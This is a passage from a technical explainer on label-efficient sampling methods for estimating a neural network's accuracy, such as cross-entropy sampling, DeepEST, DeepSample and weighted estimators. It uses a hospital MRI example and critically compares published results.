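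They tested this on 34 image classification tasks with a version of CLIP, a network that can classify images by matching them to text descriptions. They sorted the images into ten groups by the network's confidence. Under proportional allocation, the variance ratio ranged from 0.57 to 1.02. When they used the network's unadjusted confidence to estimate the variances for Neyman allocation, the ratio fell as low as 0.43 on some tasks. But it exceeded 1 on 14 tasks and reached 1.38 on a set of especially difficult photographs.

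The same risk appeared on data with a natural shift. Fogliato and colleagues trained a network on wildlife photographs from the iWildCam collection and adjusted its confidence to match its accuracy on held-out photographs from the same locations. On photographs from other locations, Neyman allocation was generally less precise than proportional allocation and often less precise than simple random sampling. The adjustment had made the confidence reliable only for the original locations.

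A second network can provide better groups. Fogliato and colleagues also grouped the images by the probability that a larger version of CLIP assigned to the smaller version's answer. With proportional allocation, this lowered the ratio from 0.74 to 0.41 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.66 to 0.18 on MNIST. The hospital could do the same if it had access to a more accurate network for its scans, but it might then prefer to replace its current network with that one.

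Li and colleagues tried surprise adequacy in place of confidence in a similar scheme and found it ineffective. They argue that a single number of this kind carries too little information about the network's behaviour. Confidence may also be unavailable when a network predicts a quantity such as a steering angle.

### Cross-entropy sampling

Li and colleagues' second method, cross-entropy sampling (CES), uses all the activations in the last hidden layer. It tries to select a small sample whose activations are distributed like those of the whole pool. If the network's errors depend on the activations, such a sample should contain about the same share of errors as the pool.

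For the hospital, the procedure would be as follows:

1. Run every scan in the pool through the network and record the activation of each neuron in the last hidden layer.
2. Divide each neuron's output range into 20 equal sections, and note which section each scan falls into.
3. Draw 30 scans at random to start the sample.
4. Draw 300 random groups of five scans each. Add the group that brings the sample's activations closest to the pool's.
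5. Repeat step 4 until the sample contains n scans, and label them.

The estimate is the unweighted share of correct predictions in the sample. For a sample of 180, step 4 takes 30 rounds and compares 9,000 groups. Selecting 100 inputs took about 8 seconds for LeNet-5 on a laptop. For VGG-19, a much larger network, it took 7 minutes on a server.

Step 4 needs a measure of closeness. Ideally, it would compare whole combinations of activations. Call each combination of sections a cell, and let p(c) be the share of the pool in cell c and q(c) the share of the sample there. The cross-entropy is:

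H(p, q) = −Σ p(c) log q(c)

The cross-entropy is smallest when the sample's shares equal the pool's. For a single neuron with two sections that hold 75% and 25% of the pool, it is 0.56 if the sample is split 75/25, 0.69 if 50/50, and 1.11 if 25/75.

A layer with many neurons has far too many cells for this to work. With 100 neurons and 20 sections each, it has 20¹⁰⁰ cells, a number with 131 digits. Nearly every scan in the pool is alone in its cell, so a small sample misses almost all the occupied cells.

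Li and colleagues therefore treat the neurons as independent and compare them one at a time. Let pᵢ(k) and qᵢ(k) be the shares of the pool and of the sample in section k of neuron i, and let m be the number of neurons. CES then minimises the average over the neurons:

−(1/m) Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢ(k) log qᵢ(k)

They justify this by saying that networks typically reduce the correlation among neurons in the last hidden layer. Later research suggests otherwise. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes neural collapse, in which training draws the activations of each class towards a single point. With ten classes, these points span only nine directions, however many neurons the layer has, so the neurons are strongly dependent on one another.

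Strong dependence may do little harm to CES if the collapse is complete. With two classes, each neuron would take one value for scans classified as benign and another for those classified as malignant. A sample that matched the shares of any neuron's two values would therefore also match the shares of benign and malignant predictions. But CES would balance nothing else, so it could not separate correct benign predictions from wrong ones.

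Equal sections may also work poorly when the pool contains unusual inputs. Suppose a neuron's activation is between 0 and 1 for every scan except one, which produces 10. If the range runs from 0 to 10 and each section is 0.5 wide, the other scans all fall into the first two sections, so CES can hardly distinguish among them on that neuron.

CES is related to structural coverage in ordinary software testing, where testers choose tests that run as many parts of a program as possible. Some researchers have applied the idea to networks by counting how many sections of the neurons' activation ranges a test set reaches. Li and colleagues show that CES would maximise this coverage if every section held an equal share of the pool. A test set for estimating accuracy should reflect the actual shares, because spreading it evenly over common and rare activations would give rare inputs too much influence.

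### Results for CES

Li and colleagues ran CES on the digits, on road images with steering angles from a Udacity driving challenge, and on photographs from ImageNet. They tested each on its ordinary test set and under some change. The table gives variance ratios relative to simple random sampling.

| Data and network | No change | With a change |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 0.588 | not tested |
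| MNIST, LeNet-4 | 0.655 | not tested |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.708 | 0.499 (8 and 0 swapped), 0.380 (7 and 1), 0.478 (9 and 3) |
| Driving, Dave-orig | 0.592 | 0.426 (parts of the image blocked), 0.375 (lighting altered) |
| Driving, Dave-dropout | 0.588 | 0.526 (parts blocked), 0.481 (lighting altered) |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 0.567 | 0.470 (lower resolution) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.471 | 0.436 (lower resolution) |

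CES needed fewer labels than simple random sampling in every case, usually about half as many. For the driving networks, the study defined accuracy as one minus the mean squared error of the steering angle, not as the share of correct predictions. Those rows therefore show that CES can help estimate an average error.

The gain on ordinary digits shrank as accuracy rose. For LeNet-5, which was right on 98.7% of them, the ratio was 0.708 for CES and 0.198 for CSS. Li and colleagues suggest switching to CSS when accuracy is very high. But a tester would have to know that accuracy is high in operation, and high accuracy alone does not justify the switch. If a 99% accurate network's errors were unrelated to its confidence, CSS would still need 3.25 times as many labels.

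CES also worked on small pools. Li and colleagues chose 30 inputs from pools of 100, and 50 from pools of 300, using partly blocked driving images and digits with swapped training labels. Over 30 random pools of each kind, the average ratio was between 0.375 and 0.594. The results varied widely from pool to pool, and on at least one driving pool the ratio was 0.946, which is almost no gain.

### The claim that the representation stays reliable

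Every ratio under change is lower than the ratio for the same network type without a change. This seems to support Li and colleagues' view that the representation stays more reliable than the prediction, although the changes were a weak test of it.

The label-swap experiments changed only the training labels, so the network did not have to process any unfamiliar kind of image.

The swap also made the errors unusually easy to locate, because nearly all were on the two swapped digits. The last hidden layer separates the digits, so it also separated correct predictions from wrong ones. Grouping the images by predicted digit would have been enough to do this. If the network trained with 8 and 0 swapped made other errors at the same rate as the normal LeNet-5, proportional sampling from those groups would have a variance ratio of roughly 0.08, compared with 0.499 for CES.

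For the driving and ImageNet experiments, Li and colleagues made the operational images by editing the test sets. They placed small rectangles over parts of the road images, altered their lighting, and reduced the resolution of the ImageNet photographs. These edits resemble some real faults, such as dirt on a camera, but leave the underlying scenes unchanged. By contrast, a hospital in another country may have different patients, diseases and machines all at once.

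Evidence from unedited data is mixed on whether grouping inputs by activations works better than grouping them by confidence. Fogliato and colleagues also grouped the images by clustering their CLIP activations, again with proportional allocation. Confidence gave the lower variance ratio on 24 of the 34 tasks, including ImageNet (0.73 against 0.97 with activations). Activations gave the lower ratio on the other ten, including MNIST (0.47 against 0.66 with confidence) and a task of judging distances in street scenes (0.69 against 0.97).

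This suggests that activations carry a lot of information unrelated to errors. Two photographs of dogs, for example, may activate many neurons differently because of the breed or the background, even though the network is equally likely to be right on both. The result does not test CES directly, because ten clusters capture much less of the representation than CES is designed to match.

### Why the estimate may be biased

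Li and colleagues describe the CES estimate as unbiased. Their argument relies on the sample having the same joint distribution over the cells as the pool. If it did, and inputs were chosen at random within each cell, CES would be stratified sampling with proportional allocation, and the plain average would be unbiased.

The procedure does not ensure this. It compares neurons one at a time, and a sample can match every neuron separately without matching their combinations. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, each either low or high, and that the pool is spread evenly over the four combinations:

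| | Neuron B low | Neuron B high |
|---|---|---|
| **Neuron A low** | 25% of the pool, all correct | 25% of the pool, all correct |
| **Neuron A high** | 25% of the pool, all correct | 25% of the pool, all wrong |

The network's accuracy is 75%. Suppose half of a sample comes from the cell where only A is high and half from the cell where only B is high. Each neuron is then high in half of the sample, as in the pool, so the CES objective takes its lowest possible value. But the sample contains no failures, so it gives an estimate of 100%. A sample drawn half from the low-low cell and half from the high-high cell also minimizes the objective, but gives an estimate of 50%.

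The simplification in CES requires the two neurons to be independent in both the pool and the sample. They are independent in this pool, but the procedure does not ensure that they are independent in the sample.

An unlucky sample does not prove bias, since simple random sampling could also draw one. In this symmetrical example, the errors of CES would probably cancel over many samples, but they may not cancel when some activations are rare. Suppose that 10 scans in a pool of 10,000 are the only ones that fall into one section of a neuron's activation range. If the network is wrong on those 10 and right on the rest, its accuracy is 99.9%.

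A random sample of 100 includes one of these scans only about one time in ten. In CES, a sample with none of them has infinite cross-entropy, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Taken literally, the objective therefore favours any group that contains one. It also disfavours adding a second, because one scan in 100 is already ten times the pool's share. Nearly every sample would contain exactly one failure, and the estimate would almost always be 99.0%.

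In practice, the strength of this effect depends on how the software handles empty sections and on the other neurons in the layer. Its direction depends on whether inputs with rare activations fail more often than others. If they do, CES would tend to underestimate accuracy.

Weighting could correct such a bias if the tester knew each input's chance of selection. In CES, that chance depends on the whole pool and on the random groups drawn in each round, and there is no formula for it. Guerriero and colleagues therefore do not count CES as probability sampling, and they point out that its estimates are not guaranteed to be unbiased or to converge to the true accuracy. A tester could estimate the chances by repeating the selection thousands of times without labelling anything. At 8 seconds a run, 10,000 repetitions would take about 22 hours.

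Any bias in Li and colleagues' experiments was probably small. The measure they call a variance is the mean squared difference between the estimates and the network's actual accuracy, so it includes the effect of bias. Their method's advantage over simple random sampling stayed about the same for samples of up to 2,500. A constant bias would have reduced that advantage as the samples grew, because the error of a random sample keeps falling. A hospital that labels only one sample cannot make this check. It could compare the CES estimate with the accuracy on the first 30 scans, which are a simple random sample, but that accuracy has a standard error of about 4 percentage points when the network is 95% accurate.

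### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar activations

Neither a matched sample nor well-chosen groups can account for differences that are absent from the activations. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls it feature collapse when a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same activations as familiar ones.

Training makes it likely that some new kinds of input will produce activations similar to those of the training data, because the network learns features that help tell its classes apart and training doesn't require it to learn others. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The activations for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because training had not required the features that distinguish them. Mahalanobis distance separated the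 dogs from the training classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

A better distance measure would not fully solve the problem. For four ImageNet networks, the same researchers trained a linear classifier to tell familiar from unfamiliar images by their activations. Even though training on both kinds of image gave it information that a tester would not have, it could not separate them clearly on the harder datasets.

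The problem may be worse for a network like the hospital's, which was trained on one narrow kind of image. All its training images are MRI scans, so the features that mark an image as an MRI scan do not help to distinguish benign from malignant. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Domain Feature Collapse* that an idealised network that keeps only the information it needs for its task discards such features completely. Real networks keep some of them.

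Yang and colleagues measured how much remained in a network trained on images of colon tissue. They set a detector to catch 95% of unfamiliar images and counted how many ordinary colon images it flagged by mistake:

| Unfamiliar images | Confidence | Distance to nearest training images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 38.2% | 26.7% |
| Chest X-rays | 3.3% | 12.4% |
| Average over all the unfamiliar sets | 53.0% | 13.2% |

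To catch handwritten digits by their activations, the detector also had to flag more than a quarter of the colon images, even though digits look nothing like colon tissue. Activations did better than confidence on average, which gives some support to Li and colleagues' preference for them, but confidence did better on chest X-rays. These tests use images that belong to none of the network's classes, so they are better evidence of what activations can miss than of how often a hospital would encounter such images.

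A more realistic case for the hospital might be an implant that none of the provider's patients had. Suppose 5% of the local scans show one, their activations match those of ordinary benign scans, and the network gets many of them wrong. CES would treat these scans as interchangeable with the benign ones. The number of implant scans in the sample would vary about as much as in a random sample, so CES would not reduce the number of labels needed to account for these errors. But experts would still label any implant scans in the sample, and the network's mistakes on them would count in the estimate.

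A network trained on more varied images may preserve some of the missing differences. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, without training it further on colon images. Using its activations, they caught 95% of the digits while flagging almost none of the familiar colon images, and 95% of the chest X-rays while flagging 0.1%. But catching 95% of the images of colon tissue types absent from training meant flagging 67.4% of the familiar colon images, compared with 40.0% using the colon network's own activations. A hospital that grouped its scans by a general network's activations might therefore separate scans from different equipment well but miss the finer differences that decide a diagnosis.

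## Sampling suspected failures and weighting them back

With CES, each input's chance of selection is unknown. The alternative is to set those chances before sampling, with higher chances for inputs that look likely to fail. Each failure in the sample is then weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. With the same 200 labels, the hospital would find more failures for its developers to study or use for retraining.

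### The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator

Let yᵢ be 1 if the network gets scan i wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let pᵢ be the chance that any single draw selects scan i. The usual way to set pᵢ is to divide the scan's proxy value by the total for the pool, which survey statisticians call probability-proportional-to-size sampling. The hospital makes n draws with replacement and estimates the failure rate φ as:

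φ̂ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ / (N pᵢ)

The accuracy estimate is 1 − φ̂. In simple random sampling every pᵢ is 1/N, so each failure counts once. A failure with three times that chance counts as a third of one. The proof that a single draw is right on average takes two lines:

E[y / (N p)] = Σ pᵢ × yᵢ / (N pᵢ)

= (1/N) Σ yᵢ = φ

The chances cancel, and the mean of n draws has the same expected value. The proof holds however the chances were set, so a bad proxy cannot bias the estimate as long as every failing scan has a nonzero chance of being drawn.

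The chances do affect the variance:

Var(φ̂) = (1/n) [(1/N²) Σ yᵢ/pᵢ − φ²]

The sum is large when some failures have very small chances.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 scans and the network gets 50 wrong. The proxy marks 100 scans as far from the training data, and each of these gets nine times the weight of each of the 900 near scans. The total weight is 100 × 9 + 900 × 1 = 1,800, so on each draw, each far scan has a 9/1,800 chance of being picked and each near scan has a 1/1,800 chance. A far failure counts as 0.2 of a failure, and a near one as 1.8.

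| 200 draws | Failures expected in the sample | Standard error | Average raw accuracy of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sampling, all failures far | 50 | 0.6 points | 75.0% |
| Weighted sampling, all failures near | 5.6 | 2.1 points | 97.2% |
| Simple random sampling | 10 | 1.5 points | 95.0% |

The weighted estimate averages 95% in both of the first two rows. With a good proxy, the hospital needs about a sixth as many labels as it would with random sampling, and with a misleading one it needs nearly twice as many. In this example, the two methods need the same number of labels when half of the failures are far, even though far scans are only a tenth of the pool.

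The last column shows the hospital's estimate if it leaves out the weights. The estimate is 20 points too low or 2.2 points too high, and more labels would not correct it. This mistake is easy to make when a method's selection step is separate from its estimator. For instance, Zhang and colleagues define estimated accuracy as accuracy on the selected inputs and describe no weighting.

Confidence can produce much more extreme weights than 1.8. Suppose the hospital samples scans in proportion to one minus the confidence, which averages 0.05 over its pool. A failure with a confidence of 0.9999 has a proxy value of 0.0001, so it counts as 500 failures. In a sample of 200, that scan would raise the estimated failure rate by 250 percentage points. The estimate is unbiased partly because such a draw is possible, though very unlikely. Software may also round a confidence of 0.99999999 to exactly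 1, in which case the scan can never be sampled.

Asgari and colleagues describe one remedy, the Hájek estimator, which divides the sum of the weighted failures by the sum of the weights in the sample instead of by a fixed number. This keeps the estimate between 0 and 100% and usually reduces the variance, but it adds a small bias.

### How DeepEST selects inputs

Guerriero and colleagues proposed DeepEST in 2021 to find many failures and estimate accuracy from the same labels. Its four variants use confidence, DSA, LSA, or a combination of confidence and DSA as the proxy.

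DeepEST first marks an input as a suspect if its confidence is below 0.7, its DSA is more than two standard deviations above the mean, or its LSA exceeds the mean plus the variance. It then gives each pair of inputs a weight w(i, j), which equals the proxy value of j if i is a suspect and zero otherwise.

The first draw is random. For every later draw, let s be the set of inputs selected so far and |s| their number. The chance of selecting input i next is:

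qᵢ = 0.8 × [Σ w(i, j) over j in s] / [the same sum over all unselected inputs] + 0.2 × 1/(N − |s|)

In other words, 80% of draws follow the weights and 20% are random draws from everything that remains.

Guerriero and colleagues based the design on adaptive sampling, in which rare cases found early steer later draws towards clusters of them. As written, however, their formula adapts very little. The sum for a suspect i adds up the proxy values of the inputs already selected, so it is the same for every suspect, and the weighted part draws evenly from the remaining suspects. The formula does not use the expert labels, so finding a failure does not affect which inputs are drawn next.

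Suppose the hospital has 10,000 scans and 500 are suspects. Early in the sampling, each draw has a chance of about 0.8/500 + 0.2/10,000 = 0.00162 of selecting a given suspect and 0.00002 of selecting any other given scan, so a suspect is 81 times as likely to be selected.

Guerriero and colleagues include the random draws so that the search can escape from unproductive clusters. The estimate also depends on them, because without them scans above the confidence threshold would never be selected and the hospital would never learn about confident errors. The draws give every scan at least a fifth of the chance it would have under random sampling, so no failure can count for more than five. If the proxy is so bad that none of the failures are among the suspects, the variance is about five times that of random sampling. At 95% accuracy and 200 labels, the standard error is then about 3.5 percentage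 points instead of 1.5.

The combined variant multiplies the two signals:

P = confidence × (1 − normalised DSA)

Normalised DSA runs from 0 to 1 across the pool. A scan with a confidence of 0.95 and a normalised DSA of 0.4 gets a P of 0.57, so an unfamiliar scan can look suspicious even if the network is confident. A scan that is close to the training data but that the network gets wrong with high confidence still has a P near 1, and only the random draws can find it.

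To estimate the failure rate, DeepEST makes a separate estimate at each draw after the first:

φ̂ₖ = (1/N) [failures found before draw k + yᵢ/qᵢ]

The first term counts the failures already found. The second is a Hansen-Hurwitz estimate of how many remain in the rest of the pool, so each φ̂ₖ is unbiased, though a single one can be far off. If the hospital has found 10 failures and the next suspect is also a failure, the estimate for that draw is (10 + 617)/10,000, or 6.3%. If the network got that suspect right, the estimate is 0.1%. DeepEST averages the estimates over all n draws, using the unweighted result for the first.

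### What DeepEST found

Guerriero and colleagues tested the four variants on five pairs of network and dataset, with 200 labels and 30 repetitions each. The pools were the 10,000 test images of each benchmark, so they came from the same source as the training data. This is the average number of failures each method found:

| Network and dataset (accuracy) | Random | CES | Confidence | DSA | LSA | Combined | Failures in the pool |
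|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, MNIST (99.05%) | 1.9 | 2.2 | 44.6 | 30.2 | 22.4 | 11.9 | 95 |
| LeNet5, MNIST (98.68%) | 2.8 | 2.0 | 65.1 | 37.6 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 132 |
| CN12, CIFAR-10 (80.66%) | 37.9 | 33.8 | 106.1 | 98.3 | 38.1 | 70.8 | 1,934 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 (93.59%) | 12.6 | 13.0 | 85.0 | 16.8 | 14.8 | 24.9 | 641 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 (70.48%) | 57.3 | 55.8 | 131.2 | 78.2 | 67.5 | 108.7 | 2,952 |

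Every variant found more failures than random sampling, although LSA barely did so on CIFAR-10. Confidence was the best guide in all five cases.

The precision results are much less favourable. The next table gives each method's mean squared error divided by that of random sampling, so a value below 1 is better. (The caption of the original comparison swaps the symbols for precision and failures found. These figures follow the definitions in the text.)

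| Network and dataset | CES | Confidence | DSA | LSA | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, MNIST | 1.12 | 1.23 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 0.40 | 1.58 | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| CN12, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 1.58 | 4.73 | 1.04 | 0.36 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 1.10 | 7.24 | 4.56 | 0.96 | 1.97 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 1.20 | 3.34 | 4.21 | 4.26 | 1.45 |

Random sampling gave a smaller error than the confidence variant every time, and a smaller error than the combined variant on both VGG16 networks. CES had a smaller error than random sampling on two networks and a larger one on three. With 30 repetitions, ratios between about 0.5 and 2 could easily be due to chance. Chance probably also inflated the ratio of 7.24, since the random draws should keep it from going much above 5.

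Guerriero and colleagues describe all the variants as comparable in precision to existing methods, which seems generous for ratios of 3 to 7. They also count a method as winning only if it is more precise and finds more failures. Random sampling always found fewer failures than DeepEST, so it could not win under this rule.

The confidence variant found nearly half of all the failures on MNIST but still estimated the failure rate worse than random sampling. On CN5, the number of failures it found had a standard deviation of only 0.68 across runs, so it probably labelled almost every suspect each time. The other half of the failures had confidences above 0.7, so only the random draws could select them, and each one selected counted as several failures in the estimate.

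The combined variant found far fewer failures on MNIST but had the smallest error. This would make sense if it suspected more inputs, including nearly all of the failures. Each labelled input would then be less likely to be a failure, but few failures would be left outside the group to distort the estimate. For accuracy estimation, including nearly all failures among the suspects matters more than having a high failure rate among them.

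Guerriero and colleagues also varied the number of labels from 50 to 800 on the most and least accurate networks. On CN5, the combined variant's advantage in precision shrank as the number of labels grew. The confidence variant found the most failures in small samples, but DSA overtook it at 400 labels, when few low-confidence failures were left. On CIFAR-100, random sampling and CES were more precise than the combined variant at 50 and 100 labels. Guerriero and colleagues point out that DeepEST is meant for rare failures, and the CIFAR-100 network fails on 30% of images, so random sampling finds many failures.

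### Why random samples often read too high

Guerriero and colleagues noticed that random sampling overestimated accuracy in most of their runs, although the method is unbiased. On CN5, 18 of 30 small samples contained no failures, so each gave an estimate of 100%.

This is expected when failures are rare. At 99.05% accuracy, the chance that 50 random images contain no failure is 0.9905⁵⁰, or 62%, so this would happen in about 19 of 30 repetitions. Those samples give an estimate of 100%, which is slightly too high. The others give estimates that are too low, such as 98% with one failure and 96% with two. Over many samples, the estimates still average 99.05% because the underestimates are rarer but mostly larger.

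The pattern weakens with more labels. With 200 labels, the estimated accuracy is too high when the sample contains at most one failure, which happens about 43% of the time.

A hospital that labels one sample of 50 will therefore probably overestimate the network's accuracy. If it finds no failures, its estimated standard error will also be zero. A better summary is a lower bound on accuracy. If the failure rate were 5.8%, a sample of 50 would have a 5% chance of containing no failures, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that accuracy is at least 94.2%.

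Sampling suspected failures reduces this problem if the proxy is good, because nearly every sample then contains failures, but a bad proxy makes it worse. In the example with 1,000 scans, if all the failures were near, a weighted sample of 50 would contain no failure about 24% of the time, compared with 8% for a random sample.

### The DeepSample designs

DeepSample (2024) is a family of five more sampling designs that Guerriero and colleagues compared with random sampling, CES and DeepEST. For classifiers, the proxy is LSA, DSA or one minus the confidence. For networks that predict a quantity such as a steering angle, it is LSA or the reconstruction error of one of two autoencoders. Autoencoders are networks trained to compress and rebuild images, and they tend to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly.

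Some of the designs use the proxy to select individual inputs. Others use it to divide the pool into ten partitions with k-means, a clustering algorithm that groups inputs with similar proxy values.

| Design | How it selects inputs |
|---|---|
| SUPS | Draws inputs in proportion to the proxy, with replacement, as in the Hansen-Hurwitz example |
| RHC-S | Splits the pool at random into n equal groups and draws one input from each, in proportion to the proxy |
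| SSRS | Sorts the pool into ten partitions and gives more labels to those that are large or have widely varying proxy values |
| GBS | Uses the same partitions, but chooses each new label where it should reduce the variance most |
| 2-UPS | Draws a partition in proportion to its total proxy value, then an input at random within it |

SSRS uses Neyman allocation but replaces the spread of the outcomes with the spread of the proxy. When the proxy is confidence, a large partition of very confident predictions has almost no spread, so it gets few labels however many errors it contains.

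GBS avoids this by using the results as they come in, but that can make it underestimate the failure rate. Suppose the network fails on 10% of a partition but is right on the first two inputs labelled there, which happens 81% of the time. The estimated variance is then zero. If GBS never sampled the partition again, its estimated failure rate there would be 0% in 81% of runs and about 10% in the rest, for an average near 2%. The software may guard against this, for example with a larger initial sample, but the usual stratified estimator does not correct for it.

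Guerriero and colleagues trained nine classifiers from scratch, three each on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They kept 15,000 to 60,500 images of each dataset as the operational pool. They also used two steering networks from the Udacity data. With 200 labels and confidence as the proxy, the designs found this many failures on average:

| Design | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
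| CES | 15.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| GBS | 28.2 | 68.4 | 86.2 |
| SSRS | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| SUPS | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| RHC-S | 70.6 | 106.0 | 142.3 |
| 2-UPS | 69.5 | 108.9 | 141.5 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

For precision on classifiers, GBS was most often among the three best designs, followed by SSRS and SUPS. When Guerriero and colleagues used the median error, which ignores occasional large misses, SSRS, GBS and simple random sampling did best. But the differences were mostly small, and they conclude that all the designs estimate accuracy about equally well except DeepEST and 2-UPS, which were worse. On CIFAR-100 with confidence as the proxy, random sampling was among the best designs, along with GBS and SSRS, and ahead of SUPS and RHC-S.

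On MNIST, SUPS can find almost five times as many failures as random sampling without estimating accuracy more precisely. The variance formula explains why. Even if the proxy equals each input's true probability of failing, and every input has some chance of failing, sampling in proportion to the proxy gives exactly the same variance as random sampling. Sampling in proportion to the square root of that probability gives the lowest variance.

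The difference is large for the hospital's three groups from the stratified example, which make up 80%, 10% and 10% of the pool and have failure rates of 1%, 10% and 40%.

| Chance of selection | Variance ratio | Failures expected in 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all scans | 1.00 | 12 |
| Proportional to the failure probability | 1.00 | 59 |
| Proportional to its square root | 0.50 | 33 |

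A tester who samples in direct proportion to one minus the confidence therefore gives up some precision in the accuracy estimate to find more failures, even when the confidence is perfectly reliable. Sampling in proportion to the square root of one minus the confidence would be a simple change and would also make the extreme weights less extreme.

The main problem with 2-UPS was extreme weights. If a partition of confident predictions holds 80% of the pool but only 1% of the total proxy value, a failure there counts as 80 failures, which lowers the accuracy estimate by 40 percentage points in a sample of 200. Guerriero and colleagues saw such shifts whenever the design drew a failure with a misleading proxy value, such as a confident error. SUPS was steadier, probably because it still samples less confident inputs more often within such a partition.

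The median error of 2-UPS was similar to that of the other designs on one MNIST network, because most runs had no spike. But a hospital that labels only one sample could still get a run with a spike. Thirty repetitions may also be too few to judge designs of this kind, since the rarest and largest spikes might not appear in any of them.

Of the three proxies for classifiers, DSA gave the most precise estimate in 112 of 270 configurations, LSA in 85 and confidence in 73. Confidence was best at finding failures in 243. These results may reflect how unequal the weights are as much as how well each proxy detects errors. One minus the confidence is close to zero for most images, while DSA varies less sharply. With DSA as the proxy, SUPS found only 24.7 failures on MNIST, so its selection was much closer to random sampling, with less risk of a spike.

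On the steering networks, SSRS did best overall, ranking first on median error and second, behind CES, on root mean squared error. The paper's text states that CES is never among the top three for precision, but the ranking by task contradicts this. LSA was the best proxy, and the autoencoders added little. LSA gave the most precise estimate in 35 of 60 configurations and also helped find large errors. On one network, SUPS with LSA found 31.9 images where the angle was off by at least 12.5 degrees, compared with 9.8 for random sampling.

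*Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) applied these designs to DistilBERT, a small language model, on three sets of texts labelled by sentiment. GBS and simple random sampling were again among the most precise, according to the summary in the 2026 replication by Asgari and colleagues.

### A bias in CES

The DeepSample results are also evidence that CES can be biased. CES uses no weights, so its average estimate follows directly from the failure counts that Guerriero and colleagues report. The three CIFAR-100 networks have an average accuracy of 60.8%.

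| Labels | Average CES estimate | Average random estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.6% | 58.4% |
| 200 | 64.8% | 61.0% |
| 800 | 66.2% | 60.6% |

If CES used its standard settings, 30 of the first 50 inputs were chosen at random, which would explain why the first estimate is close. As the method chose more of the sample itself, the estimate rose to more than 5 points above the truth. A gap of that size over 30 repetitions on three networks is very unlikely to be due to chance. The DeepEST experiments are consistent with this, since the CES estimate on CIFAR-100 began to diverge at 200 labels.

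The failure counts on MNIST and CIFAR-10 show no such gap, so the bias depends on the network or the data. Where the bias occurs, labelling more scans can make the estimate worse.

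## Comparisons of sampling methods on shifted data

Most results for CES, DeepEST and the DeepSample designs come from test sets drawn from the same source as the training data. Zhang and colleagues ran a much broader comparison that includes shifted data. For classifiers, random selection missed the true accuracy by about 2 percentage points on average, and DeepEST missed it by almost 23. But most of DeepEST's error probably arose because they omitted a correction.

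### Fifteen methods and five kinds of shift

The comparison covers 15 ways of choosing inputs and 13 networks. The networks classify handwritten digits, film reviews or Android apps (as malicious or harmless), or predict steering angles from road images. Of the 30 settings, 13 use an ordinary test set. In the other 17, half of the pool is ordinary and half has one of five kinds of shift:

- corruption, such as blur or noise
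- adversarial changes
- natural shift, where the data come from a different collection
- temporal shift, where apps from 2018 or 2019 join a pool from 2017
- label shift, such as a pool of digits with 34% zeros and only 2% sevens

Each method chose 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs. Zhang and colleagues then measured the gap between the estimated accuracy and the accuracy on the whole pool. For the steering networks, they defined accuracy as one minus the root mean squared error of the angle. The table gives the average gap in percentage points for nine of the methods. Some of these averages appear in the paper, and the rest are calculated from its results for each setting.

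| Method | Inputs it chooses | Classification (22 settings) | Steering (8 settings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any, with equal chances | 1.97 | 1.60 |
| Standard deviation | A set with widely varying features | 2.16 | 2.22 |
| Geometric diversity | The same, with another measure of variety | 2.19 | 2.18 |
| CES | A set whose activations match the pool's | 3.28 | 10.03 |
| PACE | Typical members of each cluster of activations | 3.61 | 2.42 |
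| LSA | Those with the highest LSA | 7.84 | 6.86 |
| DeepEST | Mostly suspected failures | 22.68 | 1.95 |
| DeepGini | Those with the least decisive class probabilities | 35.87 | not applicable |
| DSA | Those with the highest DSA | 73.07 | not applicable |

The figure for DSA is so large because the network was wrong on 84% of the inputs with the highest DSA. Accuracy on such a selection is almost useless for estimating accuracy on the pool, but this is not evidence against using DSA to guide a weighted sample.

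DSA was surprisingly successful at finding failures. On the ordinary film reviews, which have only two classes, between 93% and 99% of the reviews it selected were mispredictions. Reversing the network's answers on those reviews would therefore make nearly all of them right, even though DSA uses only that network's activations. In Weiss and Tonella's tests, DSA was worse than confidence at finding errors in film reviews. The high rate of mispredictions could arise if the software grouped the test reviews by their correct class instead of their predicted class, because a misclassified review often has activations typical of its predicted class. Zhang and colleagues give these details only in their code, so this is just a possible explanation.

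### The missing weights in the DeepEST result

DeepEST is meant to weight the failures it finds, but Zhang and colleagues calculate accuracy from the selected set and do not mention weights. Readers can use their published failure counts to check how omitting the weights would affect the accuracy estimate.

In the first setting, a small digit network called LeNet-1 has a true accuracy of 94.86%. DeepEST found 38 failures on average, and the average budget was 125 labels. The unweighted accuracy of the sample is therefore 87/125, or 69.6%, which is 25.3 points too low. Zhang and colleagues report an error of 25.57. The same calculation for all seven digit settings gives:

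| Digit pool | True accuracy | Failures found | Error without weights | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, LeNet-1 | 94.86% | 38.0 | 25.3 | 25.57 |
| Ordinary, LeNet-4 | 96.79% | 36.0 | 25.6 | 26.08 |
| Ordinary, LeNet-5 | 98.68% | 34.75 | 26.5 | 26.35 |
| Corrupted, LeNet-5 | 92.07% | 47.0 | 29.7 | 30.28 |
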